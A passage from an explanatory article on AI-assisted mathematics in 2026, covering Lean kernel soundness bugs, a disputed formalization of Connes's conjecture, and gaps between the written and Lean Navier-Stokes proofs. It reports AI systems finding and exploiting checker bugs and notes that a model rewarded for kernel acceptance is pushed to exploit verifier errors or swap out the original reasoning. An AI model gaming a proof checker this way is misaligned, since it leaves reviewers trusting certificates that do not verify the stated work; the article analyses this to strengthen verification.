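All five flags were correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55% of such flags were right, five in a row would still be correct about 5% of the time. The automatic audits of papers did worse, and their mathematical objections were often judged false. Castillo-Ramirez used a model from 2026 to read papers in his own field, and nobody had planted errors in them.

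He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it did not flag, so the five flags are evidence about its false alarms but not about its detection rate. He writes that finding nothing is far from a Lean certificate. For him the advantage is that a flag is quick to check. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals run an AI check on each submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections it raises.

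## Three 2026 results that Lean accepted and mathematicians questioned

A Lean certificate is much stronger evidence than an AI reviewer's failure to find a mistake. But the kernel judges a formal statement and a formal proof, while mathematicians read and cite a conjecture and an argument in prose. A formalization supports a published result fully only if it meets three conditions, and in 2026 a different case called each of them into question:

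| Condition | What it means | What happens if it fails | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The kernel accepts only valid proofs | Lean accepts a false statement | A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture |
| Faithful statement | The formal statement means the same as the original | Lean accepts a valid proof of something else | OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| Faithful proof | The formal proof follows the written one | The theorem is true, but the written argument may still contain errors | OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof |

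Only the Collatz case is a confirmed failure of Lean itself.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. To disprove the conjecture, someone would have to show that some starting number never reaches 1.

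In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. So did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the incident in a postmortem. The extracts posted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, give this timeline:

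| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | nanoda receives a fix for an unrelated bug that Jeremy Chen had reported |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the disproof |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the kernel bug |
| One hour later | Lean's developers post a repair, which Joachim Breitner reviews |
| 28 July | Lean 4.32.2 comes out with the repair |

The kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code does check it, so a proof written in the usual way could not trigger the bug. The disproof contained a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as an error in the software, not in the logic on which Lean rests.

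Gopinathan's reduction showed that the problem had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof. A standard rule of logic says that anything follows from it, and in Lean this takes one line:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Here `P` can be any statement and `h` is a proof of `False`. The rule is harmless as long as no such proof exists. With one, you could prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation, or 2 + 2 = 5. Similarly, in ordinary algebra, if 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers are equal.

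nanoda did make the check that the official kernel had skipped, but the older version omitted a different one. The disproof exploited both gaps at once. In the place that the kernel never inspected, it put an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had become public a few days earlier, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

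A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents this checker, written in Lean itself, as part of a project to prove Lean's kernel correct. That project had already found one soundness bug. But lean4lean's code for this kind of definition is a port of the official kernel's code and includes the same error, so it was not an independent check in this case.

### Further kernel bugs, many of them found by AI

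A week before Kumar's bug, Patrick Hulin had found another such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat.

The notes for the August update, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), list several more. Two of them, together with the Collatz bug, show how much a second or third checker can help:

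| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check on a definition (July, Collatz) | Lacked this bug, but an outdated version had another and accepted the disproof | Had the same bug |
| Wrong answer on whether an expression is a proposition (August) | Accepted the bogus proof too | Probably unaffected, according to Lean's developers |
| Comparison of two expressions that depended on earlier comparisons (August) | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |

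The second row is the most troubling, because one bogus proof passed two kernels written by different people, much as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But no checker in the table failed every time. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, and lean4lean would probably have rejected the bogus proof about propositions.

OpenAI's internal models found the comparison bug, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The models also produced an exploit for the bug in the second row. A model rewarded when the kernel accepts a proof has an incentive to exploit the kernel's errors, as with AlphaEvolve's scoring functions. The usual defence for untrusted proofs is Comparator, which rechecks a finished proof separately. It stops attacks that depend on running inside Lean's process, but the Collatz bug could get past it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*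 (2026) therefore recommends also updating nanoda.

A fault outside the kernel can mislead a reader too. In September, while testing a code-review tool, the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find such a fault in a routine that cuts pieces out of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of the result, in which Lean 4.33.1 displays a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue checkmarks.

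None of this gives much reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The known exploits needed unusual constructions that a person or model had to assemble, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain one by accident. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. The risk is greater for proofs from a system that has searched hard for anything the kernel will accept.

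### What Connes conjectured

Mathematicians questioned whether the formal statement in OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture has the right meaning. The conjecture concerns how much information about a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it.

To build it, one forms sums of the group's elements with complex coefficients, such as 2g + ih, and multiplies them using the group's own multiplication. Adding certain limits of such sums produces the group von Neumann algebra L(G). Two different groups can have the same algebra, and groups with four elements already show this. Let g generate a group in which g⁴ = 1, and set

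a = g² and b = ½[(1 − i)g + (1 + i)g³].

Then a² = g⁴ = 1. Squaring b gives

b² = ¼[−2i·g² + 4 + 2i·g²] = 1.

The elements a and b commute, and 1, a, b and ab generate the whole algebra. These four elements also form a group in which every element squares to 1. So this second group has the same algebra as the first, although only the first contains an element of order four, meaning one whose fourth power is the first to equal 1.

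Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this loss of information cannot happen for a special class of infinite groups. They have two properties:

- **Infinite conjugacy classes (ICC).** For every element g except the identity, the products hgh⁻¹ take infinitely many values as h runs through the group. In a commutative group hgh⁻¹ is always g, so no commutative group is ICC.
- **Property (T).** Suppose the group acts on a Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, by motions that preserve distances. Then it can't carry any point arbitrarily far away.

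The integers under addition lack property (T), because each integer n can act on a line by shifting it n steps, so the point 0 can be moved arbitrarily far. Every finite group has the property, but *Groups of Circle Diffeomorphisms* notes that no infinite commutative group does. A larger group with property (T) can still contain an infinite commutative subgroup, because the rest of the group restricts how the subgroup can act.

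The conjecture was that if a countable ICC group G has property (T), and L(G) is isomorphic to L(H) for some group H, then G and H are isomorphic. Isomorphic means identical except for the names of the elements. A counterexample would be two groups that are not isomorphic but have isomorphic algebras, where at least one of the groups is ICC and has property (T).

### Two disproofs within days of each other

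OpenAI announced such groups on 1 August 2026, as one of ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the ten manuscripts fill 249 pages and that the code repository lists no `sorry`. The absence of `sorry` does not show whether the formal definitions match the conjecture's, and the same model wrote both the argument and the formal version.

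Shuoxing Zhou had assembled a draft of a different disproof by 27 July. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) reports that he found it mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex and Danus, the successor to Rethlas, and then reorganized and checked the material himself. The paper also describes how the two constructions are related.

Both build each group from an infinite commutative group D and another group H that acts on D. A Fourier transform turns D into a space of points on which H also acts. The algebra depends on how H moves those points, but not on how they add. So two groups can have the same algebra if some rearrangement of the points preserves volume and is compatible with the action of H, even if it doesn't preserve addition.

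OpenAI keeps H and changes D. In one group, every element of D other than the identity has order two, while in the other, some elements of D have order four, as in the example with a and b. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so in both groups every element of finite order lies in D. Only one of the groups therefore has an element of order four, so they can't be isomorphic.

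Zhou instead keeps D and H and changes the action. A small version of his rearrangement sends (x, y, z) to (x, y, z + xy), where each value is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It permutes the eight possible points, and doing it twice restores them. But it does not respect addition, because it leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) unchanged and sends their sum, (1, 1, 0), to (1, 1, 1).

OpenAI's construction produces an infinite family of groups with the same algebra. Weisstein notes in the MathWorld entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the family also answers Sorin Popa's 2013 question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can have the same algebra.

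### The objection to the formal statement

J. L. Nielsen objected that the formal objects in OpenAI's Lean code do not match those in the conjecture. If the objection is correct, the certificate is a misformalization, like the OEIS disproofs that relied on including n = 0.

Whether a difference of this kind matters depends on where it occurs. *W\*-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center* (2025) states the conjecture with conditions on only one of the two groups, G. A formal disproof that establishes ICC and property (T) for G would therefore be complete even if it does not establish them for H. H has both properties anyway, because its algebra is isomorphic to G's. A group is ICC exactly when its algebra has a trivial centre, meaning that only multiples of 1 commute with everything in it, and isomorphic algebras have isomorphic centres. Connes and Vaughan Jones proved in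 1985 that, for ICC groups, the algebra also determines whether the group has property (T).

A mismatch in a definition would be more serious. Suppose a file defined property (T) using only actions on finite-dimensional spaces. Some infinite groups without the real property (T) meet this weaker condition, so the kernel would accept a disproof based on them even though it would not refute the actual conjecture. A reviewer has to trace each definition in the final statement back to the library or to basic terms. For this conjecture, that includes the definitions of both properties, L(G) and the two kinds of isomorphism.

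The available specialist evidence does not establish Nielsen's objection. Zhou, who works on the same problem, describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T) and explains why they have isomorphic algebras. Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved. Both are judgments about the mathematics rather than audits of the Lean definitions, so the code could still have a flaw.

Even if the code had a serious flaw, the conjecture would probably still be false, because Zhou's disproof does not rely on the code. Zhou uses a different pair of groups and a different argument that they are not isomorphic. The two disproofs aren't fully independent, since OpenAI's models helped with both, but a shared error would have to occur in two different constructions. Zhou thanks three professors for comments and another mathematician for a careful reading. One of the professors, Cyril Houdayer, proposed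 a narrower version of the conjecture for certain groups with a geometric origin, which the counterexamples do not settle.

Lean has checked only part of Zhou's argument. He used Lean 4.32.1 for selected steps. That version still contained the Collatz bug, though an ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger it. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional formalization" of his counterexample. Such a formalization normally takes some outside results as assumptions, which a reader has to check separately.

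### A correct Lean proof from a wrong written one

Even if the kernel is sound and the formal statement is right, the formal proof can still differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a short example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1, which is true. The written proof factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative there. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

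They gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the right factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A proof of this kind can look like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  have h2 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h2]
  exact mul_nonneg h1 (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
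```

The command `ring` proves identities between polynomials. It would fail with the wrong factorization, and a model that has to make the file compile would look for another one. This refutation loop works well on the formal proof, but it doesn't correct the written proof, which still contains the error next to a certificate that the theorem is true.

In a second example, a correct written proof shows that for a symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates until A is diagonal, then adds up the squares of its eigenvalues. The Lean proof adds up the squares of A's entries without changing coordinates. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are valid, but checking the Lean proof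 does not verify the written one.

### Four derivatives in the paper and five in Lean

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute posed seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September with an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI published the proof in prose with a formal version in Lean.

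Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two. One difference concerns an estimate for functions F of two periodic variables, y₁ and y₂. The task is to find a function φ with average zero that satisfies

(√2 − 1)·∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

and to bound φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. The written paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5.

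The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. A Fourier series writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and solving the equation divides each wave's coefficient by a multiple of

(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

This number can be small, which makes the result large, but not too small. Put q = k₁ − k₂, so that the number equals √2k₁ − q. Multiplying it by √2k₁ + q gives 2k₁² − q², a whole number that is not zero because √2 is irrational. Its size is therefore at least 1, and the divisor is at least 1/(√2|k₁| + |q|) in size. Dividing by it multiplies a coefficient by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k. The powers then combine as follows:

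| Step | Effect on the size of each term, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| F has m + 4 bounded derivatives | (1 + \|k\|)^−(m+4) |
| Take m derivatives of the solution | multiply by (1 + \|k\|)^m |
| Divide by the small number | multiply by 1 + \|k\| |
| Result | (1 + \|k\|)^−3 |

About r pairs k have length close to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of r·r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which grows without limit. The Lean proof takes one more derivative than this method needs, so its terms have size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴.

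A reader can therefore confirm the paper's estimate by hand, although the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish it. The two bounds can differ greatly. If F is a single wave that oscillates n times, each derivative multiplies the wave's size by a factor proportional to n, so the Lean bound grows faster by a factor of n. A mathematician reusing the four-derivative version has to rely on the written argument.

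### A different route through the pressure bound

The other difference is in a lemma showing that two solutions of the equations must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. Both proofs bound an integral of w and the corresponding difference in pressure over the edge of a region of size R. The bounds use B, a measure of the size of w in that region, and C, a constant that doesn't depend on R. The Lean bound also uses A, which measures how steeply w changes:

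Paper: (C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]

Lean: C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, since R⁻¹ times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The other terms can differ greatly. If w oscillates rapidly with small amplitude, B is small and A is large, so the Lean bound can be much weaker.

The written proof cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that appear when one recovers the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operations, which requires an extra derivative and so brings A into the bound. The proofs probably differ because the simpler fact was easier to formalize. As a result, the Lean code does not check whether the paper applies the cited theorem correctly.

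Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they write that the Lean code shows the theorem itself to be correct. They object that intermediate lemmas in the paper could be wrong without affecting the Lean proof. The code repository describes its contents as formalizations of the paper's "results". If "results" means only the main theorems, differences in the lemmas do not contradict that description, but readers could easily think it covers the whole paper.

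They also used Astra to help find the differences and told it that they suspected a mistranslation. That could produce false alarms, but they quote the relevant Lean code, so readers can check both examples. They do not report how many lemmas they compared, so the examples don't show how often the two versions differ. They predict that OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, also contains substantial mistranslations, but they have examined it only briefly.

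### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that faithfully translating mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Suppose a translator has to translate the sentence "let n be the number of steps after which program P stops". The sentence defines a number only if P stops, and a translator that had to determine this for every such program would have to solve the halting problem. Other sentences lead to still harder questions, such as whether P stops on every possible input. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there exists". Bastounis and colleagues claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical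 text can be arbitrarily high in this hierarchy.

This claim is about the worst case. It would rule out a program that resolves every ambiguity in every possible text, but a particular paper can still be easy to translate. Similarly, provers find many proofs even though no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has one. A translator can also often leave the question open. In the example, it could add the hypothesis that P stops and translate the rest, which keeps the sentence's meaning without settling whether n exists.

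The abstract says informally that faithful translation is harder than "any computational problem". That is too strong even if the theorem is right, because some problems lie beyond the whole arithmetical hierarchy. The two Navier-Stokes examples don't depend on such difficulties, since the estimates differ visibly and people found the differences by comparing them.

Their practical argument is stronger and doesn't need the theorem. When a system keeps revising a formal proof until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to preserve the original reasoning, and the process favors replacing that reasoning if it is wrong. Translating the finished Lean proof back into prose would not solve this, because someone would still have to check that the new text matches both the code and the original.

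### Where the Navier-Stokes proof stands

Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, but that the result must still hold up to further scrutiny. The study by Bastounis and colleagues does not weaken the case for the theorem. Acceptance of the theorem still depends on a sound kernel and on a final statement that matches the Clay problem. Bastounis and colleagues did not set out to test these conditions.

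The public dispute has been mainly about credit. Two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge, had been working on the same problem, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution follows a method similar to theirs. OpenAI's Bubeck denies that their work influenced the solution. Who deserves credit does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Lean has accepted the proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance over at least two years before the institute considers it for the prize.

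### Checking the kernel, the statement and the prose

More papers will need such checks. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026. The number of papers disclosing the use of AI for formalization or verification rose from 23 in March (0.4% of that month's papers) to 164 in the first 20 days of August (3.7%). A language model classified the papers based on their disclosures, and a manual check of its classifications is still under way.

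The remedy for kernel bugs is to run a finished proof through at least one other independently written checker and to keep both checkers up to date. The Collatz disproof passed the checker nanoda only because the copy was a week old. Authors can help by reporting exactly what they ran. *Weak Factorization and Product Systems Over Groupoids* (2026) names its versions of Lean and the mathematical library, and reports that its proofs use no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. It also lists what the code leaves out, including every part of the paper that involves operator algebras. Readers can use the version number to check whether a later release fixed a kernel bug, and then run the proof again.

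Checking the statement requires a person who knows the field. The reviewer has to read the final theorem and every definition it depends on, but can ignore most of the formal proof, even if it has tens of thousands of lines. For the Connes conjecture, a specialist in operator algebras could settle whether Nielsen's objection is right by publishing such a review.

A referee needs to check the prose separately, with the Lean code as an aid, because mathematicians learn methods from papers and reuse their lemmas. Hardly anyone publishes a proof in purely formal steps, and Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to. Authors can make the referee's work easier with a table that links each statement in the paper to its formal counterpart. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes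 such a table and points out where the two versions differ. For example, the Lean version requires certain graphs to have degree at least 7, while the paper requires only 5. The paper explains that this makes no difference because every random graph it uses has a larger degree. OpenAI's paper could have included a similar note, since its Lean proof uses five derivatives where the text uses four.
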